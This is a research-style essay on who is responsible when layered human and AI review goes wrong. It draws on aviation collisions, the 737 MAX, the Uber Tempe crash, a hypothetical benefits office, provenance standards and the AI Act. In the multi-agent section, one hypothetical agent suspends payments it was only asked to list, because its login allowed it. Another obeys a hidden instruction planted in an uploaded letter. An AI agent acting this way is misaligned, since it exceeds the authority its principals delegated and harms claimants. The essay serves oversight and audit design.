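Both crews did what their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator told pilots to follow TCAS even if the controller contradicted it. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called it a backup to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller came first. Two Japan Air Lines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

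Other safeguards failed that night partly because they shared a cause. According to the final report by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), maintenance in Zurich had disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. Maintenance had also shut down the main telephone system, and the backup line did not work. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and tried three times to call. An audible alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it. The second controller on the night shift was resting, as the company had allowed for years.

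Part of the later priority rule had already been written down before the collision. A month after the collision, ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, sent a letter citing its 1997 training guidance. Under that guidance, pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. Other documents were less clear or said the opposite. ICAO therefore strengthened its procedures, and the changes applied from November 2003.

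Under the wording ICAO proposed, pilots must follow a TCAS order at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or nearby ground take precedence over TCAS. Controllers must not try to change the plane's path until the pilot reports returning to their instructions. The rule for pilots is now also law in Britain, as the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out.

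### Who decides when the layers disagree

The aviation rule favors TCAS over the controller because TCAS has fresher information in the last seconds before a collision and can coordinate both aircraft. The rule doesn't assume that machines know better than people in general. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, an automatic system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the EDPS describes how pilots with too little training and information struggled to override it. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

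An organisation with several layers of AI review therefore needs to decide whose judgment takes priority on each question. In the benefits office, a caseworker who has read the payslips should be able to overrule both the model and a supervisor who has seen only the screen on a claimant's income. The supervisor might have the final say on how to interpret a benefit rule. If she had to open the file before reversing a caseworker's rejection of the model's recommendation, the office would not lose good objections because she was rushing to meet a deadline.

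Everyone who gives orders needs to know the ranking, since two manuals with different rankings helped cause the collision. The people at each layer also need to know when another layer has acted. The German investigators recommended sending TCAS orders automatically to controllers' screens, because the Zurich controller did not have that information. The equivalent in the benefits office would be to show the supervisor when a caseworker has rejected a recommendation, and why.

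A ranking can prevent lower-ranked checkers from correcting a mistake by whoever ranks first. ICAO makes an exception that lets pilots disregard orders that would endanger the aircraft. The benefits office could similarly let any caseworker hold a payment for a day, but not cancel it over the supervisor's objection.

The office also needs a default for disagreements that the ranking doesn't settle, and this choice can matter as much as the number of reviewers. The 64 per cent catch rate for two independent reviewers applies if one objection is enough to stop a recommendation. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct recommendations, that default stops 32 of the 50 daily errors but also about 38 correct recommendations. Requiring both reviewers to object would stop only eight errors, but fewer than one correct recommendation a day. Letting the supervisor freely reverse rejections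 moves the office towards the second result, even though it looks like an added safeguard.

The better default depends on which mistake does more damage and how easily the office can undo it. A person who loses a month's rent money may be evicted before an appeal succeeds, so the office might keep paying an existing claimant while a third person settles the disagreement. It might hold a large first payment to a new bank account, because recovering money from a fraudster is difficult. The office should also decide in advance whether claims wait or go through when nobody countersigns them, for example because the supervisor is ill.

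### One after the other, or separately

The supervisor currently reviews recommendations that a caseworker has already approved, which gives her a reason to check less carefully. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and he suspects that having so many was part of the problem, because reviewers do less when they know that others have checked before them and more will check afterwards. A single crash can't show that fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

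The alternative is for two people to judge each recommendation without seeing each other's answers. Neither can then rely on the other's judgement, and the office knows that any case they disagree on needs attention. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is similar.

Blind review doesn't prevent loafing, however. Partners in the experiment by Cymek and colleagues worked in parallel and couldn't see each other's checks, but they still did less than people working alone. Giving reviewers individual feedback or different jobs addresses this problem. Gaube and colleagues recommend explicitly allocating tasks with clear goals when several people share oversight. A supervisor who alone is responsible for checking payslips can't assume that a caseworker has done it, but she also has no backup if she misses something.

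In the benefits office, parallel review would take the supervisor only slightly more time than sequential review. If the caseworkers reject 20 wrong recommendations and 19 correct ones, she still has to review the other 961 in sequence, compared with 1,000 in parallel. Sequential review saves her much time only if she relies on the caseworkers' judgement, which removes most of the reason for having her. Settling disagreements adds more work to parallel review. With 25 of the errors invisible and both reviewers at full effort, they would disagree on about 45 cases a day. A third person who spent eight minutes on each would need six hours.

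Two blind reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If each reviewer finds 20 errors and 16 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25. But this estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find. In the office's case, both reviewers are unable to see the same 25 of the 50 errors, so they would find 24 between them and conclude that they had missed only one, when they had missed 26.

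## How do approval layers hide where a decision was made?

A letter stopping someone's benefit names the caseworker who approved it and the supervisor who countersigned it. But often other people had largely settled the decision months earlier, when they chose what the model would predict or which cases would get a proper check.

### One stopped payment

Suppose the benefits office also uses its model to review people who already receive benefits. The model scores each claim from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles claims the office stopped in the past. It recommends stopping payments on any claim that scores 70 or above.

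The caseworkers can fully check only some cases, so a manager has set the software to flag those that score from 65 to 75, where the model is least certain. If 150 cases a day fall in that band, checking them fully at eight minutes each takes 20 of the caseworkers' 30 hours a day. That leaves about 42 seconds for each of the other 850 cases.

One claimant has two part-time jobs and still qualifies for her benefit, but the model misreads her payslips and gives her a score of 76. The table traces how her payment came to be stopped, working backwards from the last signature.

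| Step | What happened | What could have kept her payments going |
|---|---|---|
| Countersignature | The supervisor signed a batch of approved stops | Opening her file |
| Caseworker's click | The caseworker approved the stop within 42 seconds | Reading the payslips, which takes several minutes |
| Default button | A designer highlighted "approve" and put a form behind "reject" | A screen that favours neither answer |
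| Choice of cases to check | The manager's band ended at 75 | A band one point wider |
| Threshold | The manager set it at 70 | A threshold of 80 |
| Training data | The supplier used old cases, few of them with two jobs, and counted every stop that nobody appealed as correct | More such cases, with the old decisions checked |
| Target | The supplier had the model predict what the office used to do | Predicting who qualifies |

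*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each party's influence by taking the probability of the harm as events unfolded and subtracting the probability if that party's decisions had been removed or neutralised.

Suppose that in 42 seconds caseworkers catch 4 per cent of mistakes like this one, and the supervisor catches 1 per cent of those that reach her. The probability that a wrongful stop takes effect is then 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95 per cent. The manager's choice of threshold added all 95 percentage points, because the model would not have recommended the stop at a threshold of 80. Without the caseworker, the probability would have been 99 per cent, so she lowered it by about four points. The supervisor lowered it by about one. The caseworker and supervisor, the two people named on the letter, therefore had much less influence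 on the outcome than the manager, and their influence slightly favoured the claimant.

The result changes if the actual caseworker is compared with a careful one instead of an absent one. If a caseworker who opened the file would catch 80 per cent of such mistakes, the probability of a wrongful stop would fall to about 20 per cent, and the actual caseworker's contribution would be 75 points. But Hu and colleagues also want other conditions, including the 42 seconds, held fixed where that makes sense. They call their measure a theoretical anchor because nobody can observe it directly.

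A large contribution doesn't prove that the manager did anything wrong. A threshold of 80 would have spared this claimant but let more real overpayments continue. It can also be hard to tell whether the threshold or the score was wrong. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a fraudulent transaction that scores 0.72 and passes because review starts at 0.75. Data scientists typically look after the score and business or compliance staff look after the rule, and neither group may fully understand how the two interact.

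The claimant sees none of this. According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, people often see only the result of such a process, such as a letter about a benefit sanction, and don't learn that automation played a part. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the supplier may count her case as another correct stop when it next trains the model.

### Four explanations

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He proposed asking whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected two common answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody together.

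Thompson (2017) concludes in *Designing Responsibility* that being replaceable does not excuse anyone. Large organisations also make it tempting to use the excuse that Thompson states as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The caseworker could say this truthfully, since any of her colleagues would probably have clicked "approve" too. But each colleague could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible.

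Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for a process that is effectively automated because the human in it only rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is content moderation at Facebook, where software chose which reported posts moderators saw and moderators had a few seconds for each. He lists seven signs of quasi-automation, including too little time, training or information. Heavy personal liability is another, and it suggests that the organisation put the person there to take the blame.

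Wagner also counts very rare disagreement with the machine as a sign of rubber-stamping, although a low override rate alone is weak evidence. More importantly, he argues that rubber-stamping obscures who is at fault, and that the automated system goes unchanged because nobody recognises it as the real decision-maker.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers reported that human error was mainly responsible. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, and the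 reading they relied on instead was misleading.

Some accidents with complex machines do not produce a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Many programmers and executives were involved, but the blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning.

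Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine decisions made in several stages, and the trouble these cause for Article 22 of the GDPR. They identify five complications, all of which apply to the benefits office:

- Human review may be adequate in general but miss a subset of people, such as claimants who score 76.
- It is unclear which stage is "the decision": the score, the threshold or the click.
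- It is also unclear whether a stage counts as significant because it could harm someone or only if it does.
- Automation at an early stage can rule out some outcomes before a person gets involved.
- Attention to the final step distracts from the steps before it.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought the last of these was perhaps the most significant. The SCHUFA ruling has since dealt with part of the problem, because a score can now count as a decision in itself. The ruling fits the manager's band less well, because the band only determines who gets eight minutes and who gets 42 seconds, without scoring anybody.

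These four ideas overlap in the benefits office, but each can occur without the others. A committee of ten attentive experts has many hands but no rubber stamp. A shopkeeper who sets up a hiring tool he bought and accepts whatever it recommends has a quasi-automated process with only one pair of hands at his end. A crumple zone requires a failure and someone to blame for it, so the office has none until a wrongful stop comes to light and the caseworker takes the blame. A staged decision can end in real human judgement, as when an employer carefully studies every application on her desk but has no influence over the ones that software removed beforehand.

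### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish recounts that within days the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

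The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in preliminary findings two months later that the car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the braking would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

The NTSB's final report, in November 2019, described more of the company's choices. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its managers could check recordings of drivers' behavior but rarely did. The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed three contributing factors, all of which it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk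 assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency.

The criminal case involved only the driver. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

This is only partly a moral crumple zone, because the driver had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the car's sensors first detected Herzberg only 5.6 seconds before impact. Wagner cites research in which people needed about ten seconds to regain basic control from an automated car, and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. So a driver whose attention had already drifted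 had little chance of regaining control in time. Uber had decided to rely on one person staying alert through long, uneventful drives, with no emergency braking to back her up.

### The 737 MAX approvals

The officials who approved Boeing's 737 MAX had more power than the driver in Tempe and didn't have to react in seconds, but some of them lacked an accurate description of the aircraft.

MCAS was the flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down. Its early version acted only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, such as those shortly after take-off, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

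In a 2020 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training said they had not known about it.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The group still believed that MCAS activated only in the original, narrow conditions. Its 2017 report did not mention the software, and neither did the manuals and training materials for American airline pilots. The two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

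The FAA group could have demanded more training, so its approval was not a formality in the way a 42-second click is. But it based its approval on an outdated description of the aircraft. Reading the description more carefully would not have revealed the error, because an outdated description can be complete and consistent. The group needed to compare it with the current software or hear from colleagues who had seen the change in flight tests. People at Boeing who knew about the change and did not pass it on had in effect decided how much airline pilots would learn.

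Responsibility was hard to establish there too. In 2022 a jury found one of the two technical pilots not guilty of fraud. His lawyers had argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed.

Under Thompson's criteria, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official whom the manufacturer misled has a good excuse. Her agency has a weaker one, because designs often change during testing and it could have assigned someone to confirm the description before the final approval. The benefits office runs a similar risk if its compliance unit approves the model in March and the supplier changes it in June, because the approval on file applies to the old version.

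### Summaries by AI agents

Suppose the office replaces its model with several AI agents. A coordinating agent receives the instruction to deal with suspected overpayments. It passes the payslips to a second agent, the calculations to a third and the results to a fourth, which has access to the payment system. The next morning, the head of the office reads that "the agent decided to suspend 14 payments".

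That sentence could describe at least two different situations. She may have authorised the agents to suspend payments whenever the calculated debt exceeded £500. Or she may have asked only for a list of doubtful cases, and the fourth agent suspended the payments because its login allowed it to. Only the first case involves a person who delegated the choice and can answer for the rule.

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) argues that a summary such as "the agent decided X" loses this distinction, which he considers decisive for whether human oversight under the AI Act has worked. He calls a related problem attribution dilution. The agent behind each action in a long chain is still known, but after several handovers it is hard to see how the action relates to the person who began the work.

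Even a detailed log may not show where a decision was made. Solozobov notes that execution logs record effects, such as a change in the payment system, but not why an agent was allowed to cause them. That reason may have existed only in an agent's instructions or working memory, which the system discarded when the task ended. Both authors argue from how such systems work, and neither measured how often real organisations lose this information.

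A human sign-off can make it even harder to tell where a decision was made. If the head of the office clicks "accept" under the morning summary, the file will show that a person approved all 14 suspensions, no matter how they were actually decided.

### When blaming the last approver is fair

There is a good case for having someone sign. Thompson warns that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all to blame or all excused, whatever each did. He criticises the official commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to judge individuals, which he thinks made its report a poorer guide for future officials. A signature can also give a reviewer some leverage. A caseworker who must answer for a stopped payment has a reason to refuse to sign until she has seen the payslips, provided her manager will accept the delay.

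American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Responsibility and authority belong together, and under these rules a pilot who must answer for a flight can also refuse to take off. Elish objects that autopilots have taken over much of the control while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Her objection is strongest where the software leaves the pilot too little time or information to use that authority.

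It is therefore fair to blame the last approver for a bad outcome if she had the power to prevent it, the information to recognise it and the time to use both. A caseworker with eight minutes, the payslips on her screen and a working "reject" button meets this standard. If she approves a wrongful stop because she didn't bother to look, she deserves some of the blame, even if her colleagues would have done the same.

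The caseworker with 42 seconds doesn't meet it, but she may still be responsible for something narrower. Thompson advises being as precise about what people are responsible for as about who is responsible. If she ticked a box saying she had checked the file, she can be held responsible for that false statement, but not for the misread payslips. Thompson also doubts most officials who say they had no choice, and would ask which alternatives she realistically had. Perhaps she could have told the manager that the checks were impossible. If she did tell the manager and nothing changed, most of her responsibility passes to the manager.

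Hu and colleagues would divide responsibility in proportion to each party's causal contribution, counting only harms the party could reasonably have foreseen. Any remaining responsibility would go to institutions that could have closed the gap but failed to. For the stopped payment, this would direct attention to the supplier, if it knew the model had seen few people with two jobs, and to the manager who set the threshold and the band. People could dispute the shares, because the caseworker's contribution can be minus four or 75 points depending on the comparison.

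Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design, with enough independence and knowledge to find faults in it and correct them or recommend changes. He admits the irony that this involves even more people. In the benefits office, somebody would be responsible for the threshold, the band and the caseworkers' workload, so a claimant's complaint could reach someone with real influence over her case.

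Such a post need not excuse everyone on the front line. Wagner points to a 2014 European aviation regulation that calls for a "just culture", in which staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training but can still be punished for gross negligence. The caseworker who did what was possible in 42 seconds would have a strong claim to that protection. The driver in Tempe would have a weaker claim because Uber prohibited drivers from using their phones at the wheel, although its managers rarely checked that they complied.

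## What must be recorded to trace a decision to its source?

The claimant with two part-time jobs lost her benefit because a supplier trained a model on old cases, a manager set a threshold, and two people approved the result without reading her payslips. Her file contains only two names and two times, so it doesn't show this. Tracing the decision would require decision provenance, a record of which people, systems, data and rules produced a decision, and under whose authority.

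Solozobov calls entries like these compliance evidence because they show that staff followed a procedure. He contrasts them with governance evidence, which lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the procedure was adequate for the risk. If the office has kept the model and the claimant's data, it can rerun the model and get the same score of 76, but it still won't know whether the caseworker had a fair chance to object.

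### A sample approval record

In *LAAF* (2026), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They report that the literature often refers to human oversight without stating who reviews an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. The record below would supply those details for the stopped payment, and software could fill in every field except the reason.

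| Field | Entry for the stopped payment | What a name and a time leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version approved | Recommendation to stop claim 4471; model released on 9 June; threshold of 70 | Whether the compliance unit had approved this model or only the March version |
| What the reviewer saw | A summary screen with a score of 76; payslips on file but unopened | Whether she could have noticed the misread payslips |
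| Time spent | 42 seconds | Whether she had time to read them |
| Alternatives offered | "Approve", highlighted; "reject", behind a form; no way to hold the case | Whether disagreeing took more effort than agreeing |
| Change made | None | Whether the review altered anything |
| Reason | "Income above limit", picked from a list | Why she agreed |
| Source of authority | Power to stop payments, delegated by the head of the office on 2 February | Whether she was entitled to decide |
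| Links to earlier steps | The income figures the model used; the manager's decisions on the threshold and the band; the supplier's description of its training data | Who had largely settled the outcome beforehand |

A recorded name and time show which account was used to click "approve" and when. If the supervisor has lent a caseworker her login, the person who clicked may not be the person named.

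The first field is harder to fill in than it looks, because a version number depends on a rule about when two things count as the same. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that software can apply a different rule from the one the organisation has declared, even when every entry is correct. For example, the office may hold that fixing a spelling mistake leaves a benefit rule unchanged, while its software assigns a new version number after every edit. After such a fix, the benefit rule now in force would appear in the record as unapproved.

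The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A supplier might retrain the model but keep the old version number, so the March approval seems to cover the June model. The office could detect this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the office can't calculate the hash itself and has to trust the supplier to report changes.

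### Linking the steps with PROV

The last row of the table relies on links between records that different people and programs keep. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a common vocabulary for such links, built on three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payslip, a score or a letter. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. PROV agents can be people, organisations or any running software, not just AI agents.

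In the case of the stopped payment, the scoring activity used the payslips and generated a recommendation. The review activity used that recommendation and generated an approval. PROV would associate the review with the caseworker and link her, through the relation "acted on behalf of", to the head of the office, who delegated the power to stop payments. PROV can also record a plan, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow. The manager's rule of recommending a stop at a score of 70 or above could therefore have its own entry and history, and an auditor who traced the links back would reach the manager as well as the caseworker.

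Under W3C's PROV standard, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for it. For example, a student may act for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the standard doesn't specify who bears responsibility "and to what degree".

The standard distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. If an artist mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the payslips were in the file under review, but the caseworker's approval didn't derive from them. The standard doesn't specify how to tell when a derivation exists, so the office's software designers would have to decide. They could, for instance, list payslips as used in a review only if the reviewer opened them.

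PROV has no specific types for the steps that AI agents add, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover the agent, each tool it runs, each model call, the prompt and the response. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics simulation explores possible settings for the next one, and an agent asks a language model to choose between them. Since each choice influences the next, one wrong answer can spoil many layers. An engineer who notices a strange choice can follow the links back to the prompt and the sensor readings, and forward to every layer that depended on it.

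Tracing forward would also help the benefits office, because once somebody found one misread payslip, the office could list every other claim that had gone through the same faulty step. However, Souza and colleagues demonstrated their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's and did not measure whether the records help people find errors. Their first version also stores only the agent's ID and name.

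A link to a piece of evidence also doesn't show whether the evidence supports the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that PROV has no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. A record could correctly link the stopped payment to payslips that prove the claimant qualifies.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that the record of an AI agent's work must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, and proposes two measures for each. The conditions apply equally well to the benefits office's mix of software and people.

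| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures | How the office could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of necessary details kept for each | The log lists each stopped payment but not the income figure behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded; amount of activity missing | The log omits a caseworker's rejection that the supervisor reversed |
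| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Share of rules the record can settle; delay before a breach becomes visible | No field shows whether the approver was a person |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | The chain ends at the last program that acted |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection; time needed to verify it | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

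The first measure in a pair can make a poor log look good. Suppose the office's log lists all 60 payments stopped on a given day but records only two of the eight details an auditor needs for each. The log covers 100 per cent of the actions, but its fidelity is 25 per cent. Similarly, a log that covers nine out of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the measure of phases. If a file has no countersignature, the supervisor may have skipped the case, or the software may have failed to record her signature. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell the difference.

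### How one missing field can defeat a rule

To check the rule "a person must approve before payment stops", an auditor has to know which claim was involved, when the payment stopped, when the stop was approved and whether a person approved it. Suppose the caseworkers and an automatic script share one account. For every stopped payment, the log lists the claim number, both times and "benefits-team" as the approver, so the auditor can't tell from the log whether a caseworker or the script gave the approval.

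Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor applies a rule to a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the question is undecidable. The rule is decidable only if the auditor can recover every field it requires by combining all the relevant steps. If the log never captures one of these fields, the rule is undecidable for every payment, even if the log holds millions of entries.

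They admit that this result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from what "required" means. In practice, the gap mostly prevents the office from proving that it followed the rule. If a payment stopped at 9:00 and the only approval came at 9:05, the office broke the rule no matter who approved. But the auditor couldn't confirm that any payment complied. The office could truthfully report finding no violations among payments stopped after an approval, even if the script had approved them all.

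Separate accounts for people and programs would fix the problem only for future cases. Besanson would have engineers start from the rules, so that the record shows which rules applied to each action, where the system checked them, the result and what happened next. This works best for rules that a program can check, and nobody has an equally mechanical test for a rule such as "the approver must consider the payslips".

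### Protecting the record from changes

A complete record is of little use if somebody can rewrite it after a complaint. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity:

- Level 0: people can change entries without anyone detecting it.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link protects their contents.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries in a chain, so changing one breaks the links after it.
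- Level 3: digital signatures let outsiders verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

Careful reading can't replace these protections. In *Hearsay* (2026), three AI examiners given records of an agent's programming work named what had gone wrong in 91, 74 and 81 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the final code. But readers didn't notice when a record differed from what had happened, and the AI examiners all overrated the evidence for their answers.

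Signatures have limits too. A signature can't prove that nobody changed the record before it was signed, or that what the record says is true.

This kind of recording can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect, checks them against rules and writes records at level 3. Across 1,000 interceptions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent took no more than about 23 milliseconds. By comparison, language models typically take between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions.

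Members of the same team built the tool that produced these figures, and the team has not yet fully audited a working system. The 8.3 milliseconds covers only the automatic check, not the minutes a person needs when the program refers an action to her. Aegis also recorded the immediate actor more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it.

### Whose authority an AI agent used

That chain matters when the head of the benefits office learns that her agents suspended 14 payments overnight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a human, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented systems reliably achieve all three.

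They also recommend keeping the path of authority separate from the path of information. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter with a hidden instruction to suspend a neighbour's benefit, and an agent obeys it. The path of authority would look normal, because the agent had permission to suspend payments. Only the path of information would show that the instruction came from the letter.

Software usually proves its authority with a token, a kind of digital pass. *AI Identity* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens that name the user and the agent in separate fields, so a payment system can read both. But when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way verify the chain back to the original person.

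The last agent in a chain may have too much power even when every handover is recorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that existing tokens can list a series of handovers, but listing them doesn't narrow the authority at each one. An agent whose only job is to read payslips could still receive the power to stop payments.

Several proposals try to close these gaps. *AIP* (2026) adds a signed block of 340 to 380 bytes to the token at each handover, and can verify its simplest tokens in under 0.2 milliseconds. *Provable Authority* (2026) checks an agent against the same organisational register that governs human delegates, including limits on single transactions and on totals. If the head of the office had authorised at most ten suspensions a night, the eleventh would not have gone through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys ways to track withdrawn permissions, which would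 matter if she had cancelled the authority at six in the evening and the agents started work at midnight.

### Measuring each party's influence

A good record can lead an auditor to the manager, the supplier and the caseworker, but it doesn't reveal how much each of them mattered. As a formula, the measure that Hu and colleagues propose for this, causal contribution, is

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's choices had been removed or neutralised).

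For the manager's choice of threshold, it came to about 95 percentage points.

Neither probability appears in a log. The payment stopped once, which doesn't show how often it would have stopped under the same conditions. The second probability concerns events that never took place. The office could test the software by running the June model again on the same payslips with a different threshold, if it has kept the model, the data and the settings. It can't have the caseworker review the claim again as if for the first time, so it would have to estimate her behaviour from similar cases, and people may disagree about which cases are similar.

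Separate contributions can also add up to more or less than the whole effect. If the supplier's model had read the payslips correctly, it would not have recommended the stop either, so the supplier also contributed 95 points, for a total of 190. But if a separate fraud rule would have stopped the same payment anyway, removing either the rule or the model alone changes almost nothing, so neither seems to have contributed. Hu and colleagues scale the shares of responsibility to total one, but in the fraud-rule case the remainder that falls to institutions could be nearly all of the responsibility.

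Hu and colleagues offer some early evidence that records can reveal problems in time to act. They trained programs to predict from an agent's first steps whether its task would fail, and the programs did better than chance on four benchmarks. In a web-browsing benchmark, a search query that didn't fit the task indicated a 51 per cent risk of failure. But predicting a failure doesn't identify its cause, because a bad query may itself result from a vague instruction. The researchers had to use their own judgement to link the bad query to the developer of the search skill.

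### What the law requires

The AI Act requires much less than the sample record contains. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. Like the oversight duties, this one starts to apply in December 2027. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) adds that providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a claimant whose appeal takes a year.

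Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. No such list applies to the benefits office, so Article 12 doesn't expressly require it to log even the caseworker's name. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) observes that the Act doesn't define "traceability" and treats a model and several connected tools as a single AI system. A draft European standard on logging, which may add detail, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026.

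*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. These logs omit when authority passes from one party to another, where oversight takes place, and who owns the final decision. A regulator could reasonably accept this reading, but a provider could also dispute it because Article 12's wording is mostly about how the system functions.

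*Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that logging and oversight are separate duties, but some products blur the two. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that stores a reviewer's decision, identity and comments, and presents this as implementing the Act's human oversight requirement. Such a platform would also log the caseworker's 42-second click as a valid entry, so the entry alone would not show that the reviewer exercised real oversight.

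Basic logging is not especially difficult to set up. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that one company did it in about 32 hours of work. But the log identified customer organisations, not the individuals overseeing the system. Identifying individuals would have required changes to the company's login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

### What a log cannot show

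Even the full sample record doesn't prove that anyone paid attention. Solozobov concedes that his framework can't distinguish substantive human review from ceremonial review using the recorded data alone. Review time is stronger evidence of neglect than of care. A caseworker who had the file open for 42 seconds almost certainly didn't study the payslips, but one who had it open for eight minutes may have been on the phone. To learn whether reviewers notice errors, an organisation has to test them on cases with known answers.

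Written reasons are even weaker evidence. The caseworker may pick "income above limit" only because the software won't let her continue without a reason. If the model drafts the explanation, it will probably read well and reveal even less about what she thought. She could also sincerely give a reason afterwards that played no part in her decision. The office can at least compare reasons with the rest of the record. If a caseworker writes that the payslips confirmed the overpayment, but the log shows that she never opened them, her reason isn't credible.

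An AI agent's account of its own actions needs the same treatment. The examiners in *Hearsay* failed to separate what the agent had merely stated from what other evidence supported.

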